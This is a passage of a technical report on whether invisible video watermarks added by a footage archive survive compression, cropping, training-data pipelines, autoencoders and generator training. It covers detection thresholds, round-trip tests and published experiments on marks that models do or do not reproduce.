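If too many clips fail, the archive can strengthen the mark, which helps up to a point. In the benchmark, doubling the default strength raised the worst clip's accuracy to 99.2% for Pixel Seal and 100% for Video Seal. It also lowered VMAF, an automatic score of video quality out of 100, from 95.5 to 86.0 for Pixel Seal and from 94.0 to 82.1 for Video Seal. At five and a half times the default, Video Seal's average accuracy fell back to 95.4% and its VMAF to 54.6. Kazempourradi and colleagues think the codec damages such a strong pattern, and they point out that the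 extractor was never trained on one.

Meta ran into similar conflicts when it introduced invisible watermarks on its platforms. Its first version raised the bit rate, the amount of data per second of video, by about 20% at the same quality, because the pattern gave the codec extra detail to store. Meta's engineers removed much of this increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark. They also noticed flaws in videos that had high VMAF scores, so they had to ask people to inspect the results. Meta's November 2025 account is good evidence that marking video on this scale is practical, but it is weak evidence about how well the marks survive, because it describes the final system's bit accuracy as excellent without giving figures for any kind of processing.

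Because marking raises a clip's bit rate, a marked clip may lose more detail than an unmarked one when a platform caps the bit rate. The archive should therefore compress some of its test clips to a fixed bit rate as well as to a fixed CRF.

### Cropping and other edits

Watermarks that survive compression equally well can differ greatly after a crop. Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped still images to the central half of their width and height, leaving a quarter of the picture. Video Seal's bit accuracy fell to 50.3% and Pixel Seal's to 82.6%, while Watermark Anything, an image system that detects the mark pixel by pixel, kept 96.4%. All three had survived ordinary compression, resizing, blur and changes in brightness.

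If the archive's clips fail detection only after cropping, much of the mark is probably still there and the detector has lost synchronisation. Aligning the cropped clips with the originals may recover the payload. Alignment won't help if the clips fail after compression alone.

Video Seal did much better in a second experiment, which used 120 five-second clips and 24 kinds of editing, including crops, rotations, a lower frame rate, short excerpts and insertion into another video. It passed in 92% of cases, meaning that enough bits matched to keep the calculated risk of a false match below one in a million. It passed even on cropped clips, which is hard to reconcile with the result for still images, since averaging over frames can't recover bits if the readings from every frame are no better than chance. The archive would have to test its own crops to know which result applies.

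Video Seal still failed when a clip appeared at half size in a corner or window of another video, as clips often do in reaction videos. It also failed on some simulated screen recordings.

### How many bits have to match

The archive can use bit accuracy as evidence only if it knows how often an unmarked clip would score as high. Suppose it uses the 96-bit version of Video Seal and has drawn its payload at random. An unmarked clip should match about 48 of the bits. The formula for chance matches gives a false positive rate of about 1.4 in a million if the archive requires at least 71 matching bits, and about 0.5 in a million if it requires at least 72. To keep the rate below one in a million, the archive should therefore require at least 72, or 75%.

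A longer payload lowers the share of bits that must match. For the same false positive rate, Kazempourradi and colleagues require 167 of 256 bits (65%) or 589 of 1,024 (58%). ChunkySeal's worst clip therefore passed with a bit accuracy of only 65.2%, even though the extractor made errors in every clip's payload.

Suppose the archive's survival test gives an average bit accuracy of 80% for some kind of processing. If bit errors are independent, a clip has about a 91% chance of reaching 72 matches. That chance falls to about 55% at 75% accuracy, 17% at 70% and only 0.15% at 60%. At 90% accuracy practically every clip passes, so a drop from 100% to 90% matters far less than a drop from 80% to 70%.

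Several weak clips can still add up to strong evidence. A clip that matches 53 of 96 bits, or 55%, proves nothing, because an unmarked clip does at least that well 18% of the time. But if the archive finds 100 such clips, they match 5,300 of 9,600 bits, where chance would give about 4,800 with a typical error of 49. The excess is ten times the typical error. For a total of N bits, the share that has to match for a one-in-a-million false positive rate is roughly

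½ + 4.75 / (2√N)

For 9,600 bits this is 52.4%. But the archive has to count every clip it tested, including those that matched badly. If it kept only the best 100 out of 1,000, even unmarked clips would pass easily.

Testing many files one at a time requires a higher threshold. If the archive checked a million unmarked files and required 72 matching bits, the chance of at least one false match would be about 38%. Requiring 82 bits would reduce that chance to below one in a million.

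### When the matches aren't independent

These calculations treat each comparison between a detected bit and the corresponding payload bit as an independent, fair coin toss. For a single unmarked clip, this is justified if the payload was drawn at random. Even if the detector returned 96 zeros, each would still have an independent 50% chance of matching its payload bit.

The argument fails if the archive uses a serial number as its payload. The number 17, written in 96 bits, has 94 zeros and two ones. If the detector tends to return zeros for black frames, an unmarked night shot could match 94 of the 96 bits.

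Adding up matches across clips can also produce a false positive, even with a random payload. For example, 300 unmarked clips of an empty waterhole, all from the same fixed camera, may look so alike that the detector returns nearly the same bits for each. About one random payload in 100 would match those bits in 60 or more places. If the archive's payload happened to be one of them, all 300 clips would match about 60 bits. The formula for independent clips would then make a chance result look almost impossible, even though the 300 clips provide little more evidence than one.

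Giving each clip its own random payload prevents this, provided the archive can tell which clip it is examining and so which payload to expect. If all the clips share a payload, the archive can test them against decoy payloads. In the waterhole example, about one decoy in 100 would match as well as the real payload, so the archive would see that the match was unremarkable.

The benchmark's unmarked clips showed no sign of false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared each of the six clips with 200 unrelated payloads, and the best match for Video Seal was 154 of 256 bits, well short of the 167 required. But six clips can't rule out false alarms on unusual footage. False alarms did vary with content for the image watermark TrustMark, whose built-in detector reported marks in as many as three of eight unmarked high-dynamic-range images, a much higher rate than for the images as a whole.

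The benchmark's tests of video fingerprints show that a threshold set using similar clips can allow more false matches than intended. The researchers set each threshold to allow 1% false matches on 500 test videos, which were 25 versions each of 20 clips, mostly from a few films. On new clips, the false match rate was between 3.2% and 6.8%, depending on the method.

Errors in marked clips can also cluster. At the most severe HEVC setting, COVER read 73.7% of bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would have read all eight bits correctly in 8.7% of cases, but Cao and colleagues measured 11.1%. The effect was small here, but it could be large in a mixed archive. An average bit accuracy of 80% could mean that 60% of the clips read perfectly and the rest are at chance, in which case about 60% would pass rather than 91%. The archive should therefore report how many clips passed as well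 as the average bit accuracy, and list results for cropped, dark and static footage separately.

### What a claim of robustness covers

Fritz argues that robustness has meaning only in relation to a *channel*, the set of changes that a video might undergo. A claim that a watermark survives compression therefore summarizes measurements on certain clips, at certain codec settings and at a certain picture quality. Fritz thinks that formal guarantees covering every transformation are unlikely. Results can be unexpected even slightly outside the tested range, as Video Seal's loss of accuracy at very high strength shows.

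A system can look more robust than it is, depending on which tests are chosen. The robustness tests Fritz suggests include still-image compression, blur, resizing and a crop that keeps 80% of the image, but no video codec, so a watermark could pass all of them and still fail the first time a video is uploaded. The lack of a video codec is partly due to the study's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission ordered it and two companion studies to inform a code of practice on labelling AI output, which covers still images as well as video.

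Fritz also complains that researchers have no unified benchmarks and few large tests under real conditions. He finished his manuscript in October 2025, and the newer benchmark partly provides a common comparison. It adds little large-scale, real-world testing, because its main video test uses six clips and it uploads none to platforms. Neither the benchmark's watermark tests nor Cao's measure deliberate removal, which is a harder condition than ordinary processing.

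A claim has to be specific for someone else to check it. For example, the archive might report that it marked 200 clips at a PSNR of 46 decibels, cropped them to 75% of their width and height, and compressed them with H.264 at CRF 28. It might also report that 188 of them then matched at least 72 of 96 bits, that none of the 200 unmarked controls did, and that nine of the 12 failures were night shots.

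## Checking what preparation for training does to a marked clip

Suppose the company downloads a one-minute film from the archive's website. The film has eight shots of elephants at a waterhole, in 1080p (1920×1080 pixels) at 30 frames a second, and the archive's detector would find the mark in the downloaded file. Before a model trains on the film, the company's software cuts it into pieces, filters them, shrinks the ones it keeps and turns those into latents. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), the technical report on a video generator with two billion parameters, describes such a pipeline step by step, and other reports from 2026 show how the steps vary.

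### Download and splitting into shots

Platforms offer a video at several resolutions, and developers may reject the low ones. The pipeline in *AlayaWorld* (2026) accepts only clips that are at least 720p, last at least three seconds and run at 24 to 65 frames a second. It would reject a 480p copy of the elephant film even if its mark survived. When the archive tests downloads from a platform, the 720p and 1080p versions therefore matter most for training.

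The software then looks for cuts. In *Hy-Nomas* (2026), it divides each video into five-minute segments, splits those at every change of shot and transcodes the results into one format. Cutting does not change the pixels, and transcoding is another round of the compression that watermark designers already test. But the elephant film is now eight clips of seven or eight seconds each, and Motif-Video's software discards any clip shorter than two seconds. A detector that needs a frame's position in the original film will no longer have it, and one that adds up evidence over a whole film now has only one scene per file. The archive should therefore test single shots as well as whole films.

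### Removing duplicates

Motif-Video's software takes the tenth frame of each video, resizes it to 320×320 pixels and computes a content fingerprint of 512 numbers. It treats two videos as duplicates if their fingerprints have a similarity above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. This step can discard a marked clip, but robustness tests have no equivalent for it because it doesn't change any pixels.

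The fingerprint's designers built it to match copies despite recompression, cropping and light editing, so two copies of the elephant film with different watermarks will probably count as duplicates. (Some simpler fingerprints are more sensitive. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding a watermark pushed the ISCC fingerprint, an international standard, past its matching threshold for 62% of images.) From each group the software keeps the copy with the highest score:

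score = 0.5 × resolution + 0.3 × frame rate + 0.2 × file size

Each quantity is scaled from 0 for the lowest value in the group to 1 for the highest. If a broadcaster's 4K copy of the film has leaked onto the web, it will be chosen over the archive's 1080p copy. The model will then be trained on a copy with the broadcaster's mark, or with no mark if the archive never marked that version. The archive should therefore mark every copy it releases, especially the sharpest.

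Groups can also grow by chaining. If clip A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C look rather different. This could reduce hours of footage from one fixed camera at the waterhole to a single clip.

### Filters for quality and visible logos

Motif-Video's filters remove videos that are very dark or very bright, nearly motionless, shaky, unattractive or damaged by compression. The limits become stricter for the later, higher-resolution stages of training. The filters are therefore likely to remove night shots and static takes, on which watermark detection also tends to be less reliable. Failing to detect a watermark in a night shot matters less for training than for a search of the company's disks, which may still hold the discarded clip.

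A strong mark could lower a clip's quality score. Motif-Video used published scoring models, such as DOVER for technical quality, so the archive can run them on marked and unmarked versions of the same shots and check whether the mark would cause any shots to be filtered out.

Motif-Video's software first uses text recognition to look for logos and subtitles. A vision-language model, which takes in images and writes text, then examines the remaining clips, and the software drops any that the model labels as watermarked. Both steps target what a person could see, so a properly invisible mark should pass. Another step finds text that stays in place in at least half the sampled frames and crops it out if it lies in the top or bottom fifth of the picture.

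If the archive puts a visible logo on its film as well as the hidden mark, the company will most likely discard the film. That may suit an archive that mainly wants to stay out of training sets, but it leaves no trace to find. If the company keeps the film, it may crop out the logo, and an off-centre crop can make the detector lose synchronisation. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests of Video Seal on video clips, bit accuracy was 97% when the crop kept 71% of each side and 80% when it kept 55%. Cutting off the top eighth of the picture to remove a logo takes away less than either of those crops.

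Filtering can remove most of a collection. *MOVA* (2026) reports that 84.57% of the raw footage by duration remained after the first stage of its pipeline, 58.75% after the second and 26.39% at the end. At that rate, about 264 of the archive's 1,000 hours would reach the model. *LynnReal-Omni* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 0.6%, but this is a share of storage space, which also falls when software shrinks and recompresses the clips it keeps. The archive can't assume that the company trained on any particular clip, so it has to mark all of them.

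### Captions, smaller frames and shorter clips

A vision-language model also writes the captions from which the generator later learns which words go with which pictures. Captioning leaves the pixels unchanged, but in Motif-Video the same model also labels time-lapse sequences and clips with several scenes, and the software discards those too.

Resizing changes the mark. Motif-Video was trained first on single images at 144p, then on video at 144p, 360p, 480p and 720p. For a 1080p original, these sizes keep 13%, 33%, 44% and 67% of the height. Fernandez and colleagues resized videos to 71% and 55% and still read 99% of the bits, so only the 720p stage lies within the range they tested. At 144p, Video Seal's pattern is certain to lose some detail, because it is 256 pixels high and the frame has only 144 rows. The mark may therefore reach the model at one stage of training but not another,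 so the archive should test each size separately.

The software also shortens the clips. Motif-Video's training clips had 33, 65 or 121 frames. At 30 frames a second, 121 frames last about four seconds, roughly half of one elephant shot. If every frame carries the mark, the shorter clip is still marked, but the detector has fewer frames to average.

### How 768 colour values become 16 numbers

Ordinary robustness tests leave out the last step, encoding into latents. Kazempourradi et al., for instance, benchmarked watermarks against compression, resizing, cropping and filtering, but not against a generator's autoencoder.

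The encoders of two widely used open generators, HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.2, shrink video fourfold in time and eightfold along each side of the picture, according to *SIGMark*. The autoencoder of CogVideoX, which Cao and colleagues used to build COVER, has the same proportions and stores 16 numbers, or channels, at each position in the latent. One position therefore stands for a block of four frames and 8×8 pixels, each with three colour values:

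4 × 8 × 8 × 3 = 768 colour values → 16 numbers, a 48-fold reduction

The generators in *SIGMark* handle the first frame of a clip separately. Each block in that frame contains only 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 values, which a latent with 16 channels reduces 12-fold to 16. A 720p clip of 121 frames goes from about 335 million colour values to 7.1 million numbers.

Some models compress further by replacing each group of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a *token*. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) describes the version in Emu3, which turns the same block of 768 values into one token from a list of 32,768. Each token takes 15 bits, whereas the original values take 6,144. A faint mark has no effect unless it changes which token a block is given.

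A 48-fold reduction doesn't mean that 47/48 of the picture disappears. Neighbouring pixels and frames are so alike that 16 well-chosen numbers can describe most blocks closely. A watermark with a random sign at every value has no such regularity, and a simplified encoder shows the consequence. Suppose the encoder is linear, so that it can record only 16 of the 768 independent ways in which a block can vary. A random pattern is spread evenly over all 768, so on average the share that remains is

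g = 16/768 ≈ 2%

In the earlier spread-spectrum example, this would cut the score of a marked frame from 48 to about 1, which is useless.

If the pattern instead has one sign per block, it makes each whole block slightly brighter or darker. The frame has only 3,600 blocks, so the intact score is lower, about 6 if brightness varies as much between blocks as between pixels. But an encoder that preserves each block's average brightness also preserves this pattern, so the score stays near 6. These scores only illustrate why coarse marks have an advantage, because real encoders aren't linear and each number in the latent also depends on pixels outside its block.

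### Why training gives the autoencoder little reason to keep a mark

Developers train an autoencoder to make its output resemble its input. Emu3's training, for example, used three penalties: one for the squared difference between the two, one for how different they look, and one for any flaw that let a discriminator network distinguish the output from real footage. A good watermark has little effect on any of these penalties.

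COVER's clips change by about 10 grey levels, mostly because of the autoencoder, for a squared difference of about 100. Losing a mark of one grey level would add about 1, so the autoencoder can reduce this penalty far more by drawing the elephants' skin better than by preserving the mark. The second penalty measures what viewers notice, and the embedder was trained to make the mark hard to notice. The third doesn't help preserve the mark either, since footage looks real without it.

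Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, measured which patterns generative image-editing models tend to remove. They added ring-shaped patterns to the coarse, medium or fine components of 1,000 images, ran marked and unmarked versions through the models, and compared the results. The medium and fine patterns mostly disappeared, while the coarse ones were largely intact. Blurring had a similar effect, but JPEG compression did not, so a mark that survives JPEG may still be lost in editing. The models remove noise as well as encoding and decoding the image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the autoencoder's effect.

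They addressed this by blurring the images while training the watermark. In one version of their system, this raised detection from 55% to 87% of marked images after a diffusion model had added noise to the images and reconstructed them, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The PSNR fell from 38.2 to 35.9 decibels, so the mark also became somewhat stronger.

### What round trips have shown so far

In a *round trip*, software encodes a marked image into a latent, decodes it again and runs the watermark detector on the result. Meintz and colleagues did this with still images, using the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent diffusion model, and of RAR and VAR, two generators that build images from tokens. The table gives the share of marked images in which they still found the mark, at a 1% false positive rate. Before the round trip, the share was 100% in every case.

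| Mark | How the mark gets into the image | Autoencoder | Detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | during generation | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% |
| WIAR | during generation | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% |
| Recipe | added to a finished image | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1% |
| Recipe | added to a finished image | RAR, VAR | 0.5%, 0.8% |
| RivaGAN | added to a finished image | RAR, VAR | 0.9%, 1.0% |
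| ZoDiac | added to a finished image | RAR, VAR | 0.9%, 1.0% |

Two more marks made during generation, Stable Signature and PRC, kept 100% bit accuracy with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. All the marks that survived need control of a generator, and all those that can be added to finished pictures, the kind the archive needs, were lost. However, RivaGAN and ZoDiac were tested only with token-based autoencoders, which are harsher. Meintz and colleagues report that RAR's autoencoder, one of these, also removes Tree-Ring, which had survived Stable Diffusion's. Only Recipe shows directly that an ordinary latent can lose a mark added to a finished image.

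Even the perfect scores warrant some caution, because the strength of the mark and the choice of images can evidently change the result. In a separate robustness test, the same team detected WIAR in 96.5% of images from the smallest RAR model, but in only 85% after the images passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

Other autoencoders give different results. *TraceMark-LDM* (2025) used two neural networks built for image compression and found that most marks survived mild compression but many failed as it increased. In a similar test, *ONRW* (2026) reported that its own mark did best, but at one setting the extractor read only 61% of it correctly.

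*SPDMark* (2025) ran some of a video's frames through compression autoencoders or a diffusion-based editor. The detector still found the mark, although bit accuracy fell as the share of altered frames grew. A developer encodes every frame, so the archive needs a harder test than this one.

COVER provides more direct evidence, because its detector reads the payload from a video latent. The 99.7% bit accuracy after mild H.264 compression means the mark reached the latent of CogVideoX's autoencoder almost intact. But Cao and colleagues embedded the mark through that same autoencoder and trained the system so that the mark would survive the return to the latent. They note that using another autoencoder would require retraining, so the result doesn't show that the mark would reach the latents of HunyuanVideo or Wan.

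### Writing the mark into the latent

If the latent is what the generator learns from, the obvious idea is to put the mark there in the first place. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, did this for still images. Their embedder receives a latent *z* and a payload *m* and adds a small pattern W:

marked latent = z + ε·W(z, m)

Here ε is the strength. The decoder turns the marked latent into a picture, and an extractor reads the 64-bit payload from the pixels. Bit accuracy averaged 95.2% over a range of edits and compression, compared with 97.8% for a similar system that marks pixels. The marked pictures had a PSNR of 31.1 decibels, while the pixel system's had 43.5. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that PSNR is misleading here because a small change in the latent can shift many pixels without looking wrong.

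They also trained decoders to add each kind of mark to every output picture. When they trained a decoder only to imitate marked pictures, it reproduced the latent mark with 94.4% bit accuracy and the pixel mark with 51.4%, barely better than guessing. They suggest that the pixel mark was too finely detailed for the decoder to reproduce. This matters to the archive because everything a latent diffusion model generates passes through a decoder, which may be unable to reproduce some patterns. However, the experiment didn't test a round trip through encoder and decoder, since the decoders started from unmarked latents.

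A generator fine-tuned on the marked latents then produced the mark in its own output, but the generator's maker had put the same message into every training latent. The archive can't mark the company's training latents directly. It would have to encode its footage, add the mark, decode the result and publish the video, then hope that the company's encoder recovers something close to the marked latent. It would also publish the autoencoder's errors along with the mark, as COVER does. To avoid those errors, the archive could decode the marked and unmarked latents, take the difference between the two videos and add only that to the original footage. It would need to check separately that the mark survives in this version, because the detector was trained on decoded video.

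### Models that interpret video

Models that caption video or answer questions about it may bypass the autoencoder, because a *vision encoder* converts a few sampled frames directly into numbers describing their content. The captioning models used to prepare training data work this way. Motif-Video's captioner received frames sampled evenly from each clip. *A Comprehensive Ecosystem for Open-Domain Customized Video Generation* (2026) describes a captioner that received only the centre frame.

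A 7.5-second elephant shot has 225 frames, so a model that samples 16 of them receives about 7% of the shot. A mark that is complete in every frame can survive this sampling, but one spread over a sequence of frames probably can't. A vision encoder is another obstacle. Motif-Video starts a video from a still picture by combining a latent, which carries the picture's exact layout, texture and colour, with the output of a vision encoder, which carries its general content. This suggests that vision encoders don't preserve fine texture well, and many marks are hidden there, though it isn't a measurement of any watermark.

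A vision encoder usually has no decoder to turn its numbers back into pixels, so the archive can't run its detector on the encoder's output. Instead, the archive can encode marked and unmarked versions of many shots and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of numbers apart. It has to test the classifier on shots that weren't used in training. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the encoder has probably removed the mark, although a better classifier might still find it.

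### A check before release

For generators, the archive can run the round trip itself, using public autoencoders. A reasonable check has four steps:

1. Take 200 shots, each in a marked and an unmarked version, and compress, crop and shorten them as a developer would. Save copies at 720p, 480p, 360p and 144p.
2. Run the detector on these copies, with a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Encode and decode every copy with several autoencoders, such as those of HunyuanVideo, Wan and CogVideoX, and preferably one that uses tokens.
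4. Run the detector again and compare the number of detections before and after.

The comparison shows which step damages the watermark. If 190 marked shots pass at 720p before the round trip and 60 pass afterwards, the autoencoder caused the other 130 to fail. The unmarked versions are needed because a decoder can leave faint regular patterns of its own that might trigger the detector. Using several autoencoders matters because the company may not disclose which one it uses, or may have trained its own.

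The archive should also pool the bits from all the shots, as in the survival test. If 200 shots each carry a separate random 96-bit payload, matching about 51.7% of the pooled bits is enough to keep the false positive rate below one in a million.

If the detector finds nothing even then, the archive shouldn't expect to find the mark in generated video, because the round trip is close to the best case, in which the model reproduces the marked latents perfectly. A mark that fails with one autoencoder may still survive another, but one that fails with all of them needs a new design before release.

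Passing the round-trip test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In a round trip, the decoder receives the latent of the marked clip. A generator has to make a new latent from noise, which will contain the mark only if the model learned to put it there from training on the whole collection. Stable Signature, PRC, Tree-Ring and WIAR marks all came through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder intact. But when Meintz and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on images carrying these marks, they detected the marks in only about 1% of the models' output, the rate expected by chance.

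## Whether a generator reproduces an ordinary watermark it was trained on

That chance-level result comes from an experiment with two generators. Meintz and colleagues had the first generator produce marked images, trained the second on them, and ran the watermark detector on the second generator's output. They would call the mark radioactive if the detector found it in clearly more than 1% of those images. The archive's pictures come from a camera instead of a generator, but its case depends on the same second step, in which a model trains on marked pictures.

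### Five marks in three kinds of generator

The team tested pixel-space diffusion, latent diffusion and autoregressive models. A *pixel-space* diffusion model removes noise from the picture itself, without an autoencoder. This takes so much computation that the one tested made only 32×32-pixel images. The latent diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, made 512×512 images. *Autoregressive* models, such as RAR and VAR, generate an image one token or batch of tokens at a time, predicting each from the earlier ones, much as a language model writes text.

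Recipe is the only one of the five marks that is added to finished pictures. In *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) hid the same 64-bit string in every image of a training set and trained small pixel-space models on it from scratch. Their extractor then read 99.9% of the bits correctly in newly generated images, so a diffusion model can learn a hidden mark from its training data. But the conditions were favourable, because every training image carried the string and the marking typically changed pixels by 10 to 14 grey levels (a PSNR of only 25 to 28 decibels). Longer strings also blurred the generated images and altered their content.

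Adding any of the other four marks requires control of a generator. Stable Signature alters the decoder so that every picture it produces carries the mark, while Tree-Ring and PRC arrange the random noise from which generation starts. Meintz's team designed WIAR for autoregressive models. At each step, WIAR uses a secret rule to divide the possible tokens into a green list and a red list, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. The detector counts green tokens, which make up about a quarter of the tokens in an unmarked image and a larger share in a marked one.

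The table gives the share of images in which the detector found each mark, at a 1% false positive rate.

| Mark | First generator | Second generator | Found in first output | Found in second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | pixel-space diffusion | pixel-space diffusion | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Tree-Ring | latent diffusion | pixel-space diffusion | 100% | 80.4% |
| Recipe | latent diffusion | not trained | 0.3% | – |
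| Stable Signature, PRC, Tree-Ring | latent diffusion | latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| WIAR | VAR | VAR | 94–97% | 36–38% |
| WIAR | RAR | RAR | 90–94% | 29–36% |

The Recipe rows come closest to the archive's situation because the first generator was trained on marked photographs. The pixel-space model reproduced the mark, and a second model trained on 50,000 of its images reproduced it almost as strongly. Stable Diffusion lost the same mark in the first round of training.

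WIAR weakened considerably from one autoregressive model to the next, but a 30% detection rate is still strong evidence. At that rate, twenty images would contain about six hits, and chance would produce that many only about once in 30 million tries. But WIAR didn't transfer between RAR and VAR, which use different autoencoders, or from either family to Stable Diffusion. An owner who relied on it would have to know in advance which kind of model the company would build.

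### One image, 800 times

Meintz and colleagues then tried to force Stable Diffusion to learn a mark by training it on a single marked image for 800 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. The detector still found the mark in only about 1% of the output. When they trained autoregressive models the same way, the detector found it in 100% of the output.

The mark's absence from the output is odd, because Stable Signature, PRC and Tree-Ring all survive Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. If the model had learned to reproduce the marked image exactly, its output would have carried the mark. It had presumably learned what the image showed but not its exact pixels. The main experiment supports this, since the second model's pictures had similar content to the first model's but a different layout and colours.

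The test was also less extreme than it sounds. Eight hundred passes over one image adjust a model's parameters at most 800 times, while training autoregressive models for 10 epochs on 40,000 images, in batches of four, adjusted each model's parameters 100,000 times. Still, the 800 passes were enough for the autoregressive models to learn the mark perfectly.

### Two ways to lose a mark

Meintz and colleagues identify two causes. The first is the autoencoder. The round trips showed that it removed Recipe before the diffusion model could learn from it.

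The second cause is the noise mixed into the latents during training. Heavy noise hides faint detail but leaves the outline of an elephant recognisable. The model's lowest-error guess at that detail is then an average of all the details that would fit, and averaging smooths out a faint watermark.

The evidence for this second cause is indirect. Three marks reached the latents intact but were missing from the output, so they must have been lost somewhere in between. Tree-Ring is the most informative case, because a pixel-space model learned it even though that model also trains on noisy pictures. Meintz and colleagues conclude that Tree-Ring disappears specifically when a model removes noise from latents. But the two models they compared differ in more than the autoencoder. The pixel-space model trained from scratch for 200 epochs, whereas Stable Diffusion, an already trained model, was *fine-tuned*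 (trained further on new data) for 10. The amount of training could explain part of the difference.

The detector also tested one image at a time, which can hide a weak trace. If training on marked images raised the average detection score by 0.05 standard deviations, the detection rate would rise from 1% to about 1.1%, which looks like chance. But the average score over 10,000 independent images would be five standard errors above the average expected without that training. A 1% detection rate therefore rules out a strong trace, but not a weak one that an investigator could find by pooling thousands of outputs.

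### Two marks that latent diffusion models did reproduce

Two other papers from the same research group report much better results. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, mark images by mixing a fixed pattern into the noise from which a diffusion model starts:

starting noise = √(1 − α) × fresh noise + √α × fixed pattern

With α set to 0.5, the fixed pattern supplies half the power of the starting noise for every image. The finished pictures look normal, but their shapes or perspective differ slightly from what the model would have drawn without the pattern. A small neural network learns to recognise the pattern's effects in the latent of a finished image.

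Kociszewski and colleagues made 5,000 marked images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and fine-tuned other models on them. When they adjusted all the main parameters of Stable Diffusion 1.4, they detected the mark in 77.1% of its images. The rate was 52.3% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. For SANA, a newer diffusion model with 0.6 billion parameters, the rate was 96.8%.

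They took care not to mistake memorisation for learning. A model that has memorised its training images will reproduce the mark along with them, so they tested each version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the point where its error on unseen images was lowest. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, this came after about five epochs. However, they set the detection threshold using clean images, without a control model fine-tuned in the same way on unmarked images. Some of the detections could therefore come from general changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's output, rather than from the watermark.

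In *BitMark for Infinity*, Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025) watermark the output of Infinity, an autoregressive model that builds an image out of bits in 13 steps, from coarse to fine. The watermark makes certain short sequences of bits slightly more likely at every step. In one test, these sequences made up 57.6% of the total in marked images and about 50% in unmarked ones. After fine-tuning on only 1,000 marked images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 reproduced the mark in 98.9% of its output, almost as often as a second copy of Infinity did. Kerner and colleagues say this is because the mark slightly changes everything in the picture, including the large shapes.

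A removal attack called CtrlRegen provides further support for that explanation. It rebuilds a picture from pure noise, guided only by the picture's content and layout. A trained generator does something similar when it starts from noise and follows a prompt. The marks that survived the attack were also the ones that latent diffusion models learned:

| Mark | Detected after CtrlRegen | Detected in output of latent diffusion models trained on the mark |
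|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 0.9% | 1% |
| WIAR | 4–18% | 1% |
| BitMark | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| SERUM | 99.6% | 52.3–96.8% |

Four marks are too few to establish a rule, and the BitMark figure comes from a variant of the attack. But the attack takes much less computation than training a generator, so the archive could try it on marked frames before release. The prospects for ordinary marks are poor, since TrustMark, which works on finished images, dropped to 1.2% in Kociszewski's test.

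### Whether camera footage can carry these marks

The archive can't use SERUM on its elephant footage, because SERUM marks the noise that a generator starts from, and a camera doesn't make footage from noise. Software could regenerate each clip from marked noise, but the elephants would look slightly different, and an archive that sells documentary footage could hardly publish an imitation.

The archive could try to adapt BitMark by encoding its frames into Infinity's bits, changing some of them and decoding the result, but this would probably work less well than marking images as Infinity generates them. During generation, Infinity gives the two possible values of many bits almost equal probability, and either value would produce a good picture. BitMark mostly changes those bits. In a finished photograph, the scene already determines what the bits should be. When Kerner and colleagues flipped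 bits at random to try to remove their own mark, the image quality suffered badly. Choosing the bits carefully would do less damage, but many of the changes might still be lost when the frame is encoded again. Even when Infinity's autoencoder re-encodes one of Infinity's own pictures, only about 77% of the bits stay the same.

The archive therefore can't apply the marks that gave strong results for latent diffusion models, and Recipe, which it could apply, failed. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues with HMARK, have designed marks for finished pictures specifically so that models will learn them, but those aren't ordinary watermarks.

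### Repeated marks and hidden echoes in music

Music generators had already shown a similar pattern. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (*Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, 2024) fine-tuned MusicGen, which composes music from tokens, on ten-second clips. They marked half the clips with AudioSeal, an inaudible watermark that takes a different form in every file. They also trained a second copy of the model on the same clips without marks. Both models then continued 200 marked snippets, and the AudioSeal detector scored the results.

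When Epple and colleagues embedded the mark once, the detector ranked a continuation from the marked model above one from its twin 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The figure was 51% with 10 embeddings, 60% with 25, and 71% with 50. The extra embeddings helped the mark survive MusicGen's autoencoder. After encoding and decoding, the detector was right 57% of the time with one embedding and 89% with 50. But the estimated sound quality fell from 4.4 to 1.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, a drop that listeners would have noticed.

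Constant tones worked better. With a 440 Hz tone, the detector could tell the models apart 78% of the time, and 68% of the time when only a tenth of the clips carried it. A 10 Hz tone, which is too low to hear, worked 71% of the time, but a simple filter would remove it. Training on 440 Hz didn't make the model any better at continuing an 880 Hz tone, so it had learned the particular tone rather than a general habit of continuing tones.

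All these tests made it easier for MusicGen to reproduce the mark, because the snippets already contained it and the model only had to continue it. The twin model sometimes continued the tones too. Comparing the two models accounts for this, but the archive will have no twin of the company's generator to compare with.

Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, used an even simpler mark. To every training clip they added a quieter copy of itself with a very short delay:

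marked sound at time n = x(n) + 0.4 · x(n − d)

The delay *d* was between 50 and 100 audio samples, or one to two thousandths of a second, which is too short for a listener to notice as an echo. The researchers trained three generators of different designs on a few hours of singing, guitar or drums. All three reproduced the echo in new sounds, and longer outputs gave clearer evidence of it. The echo survived even when one generator's training software randomly changed the pitch of most clips.

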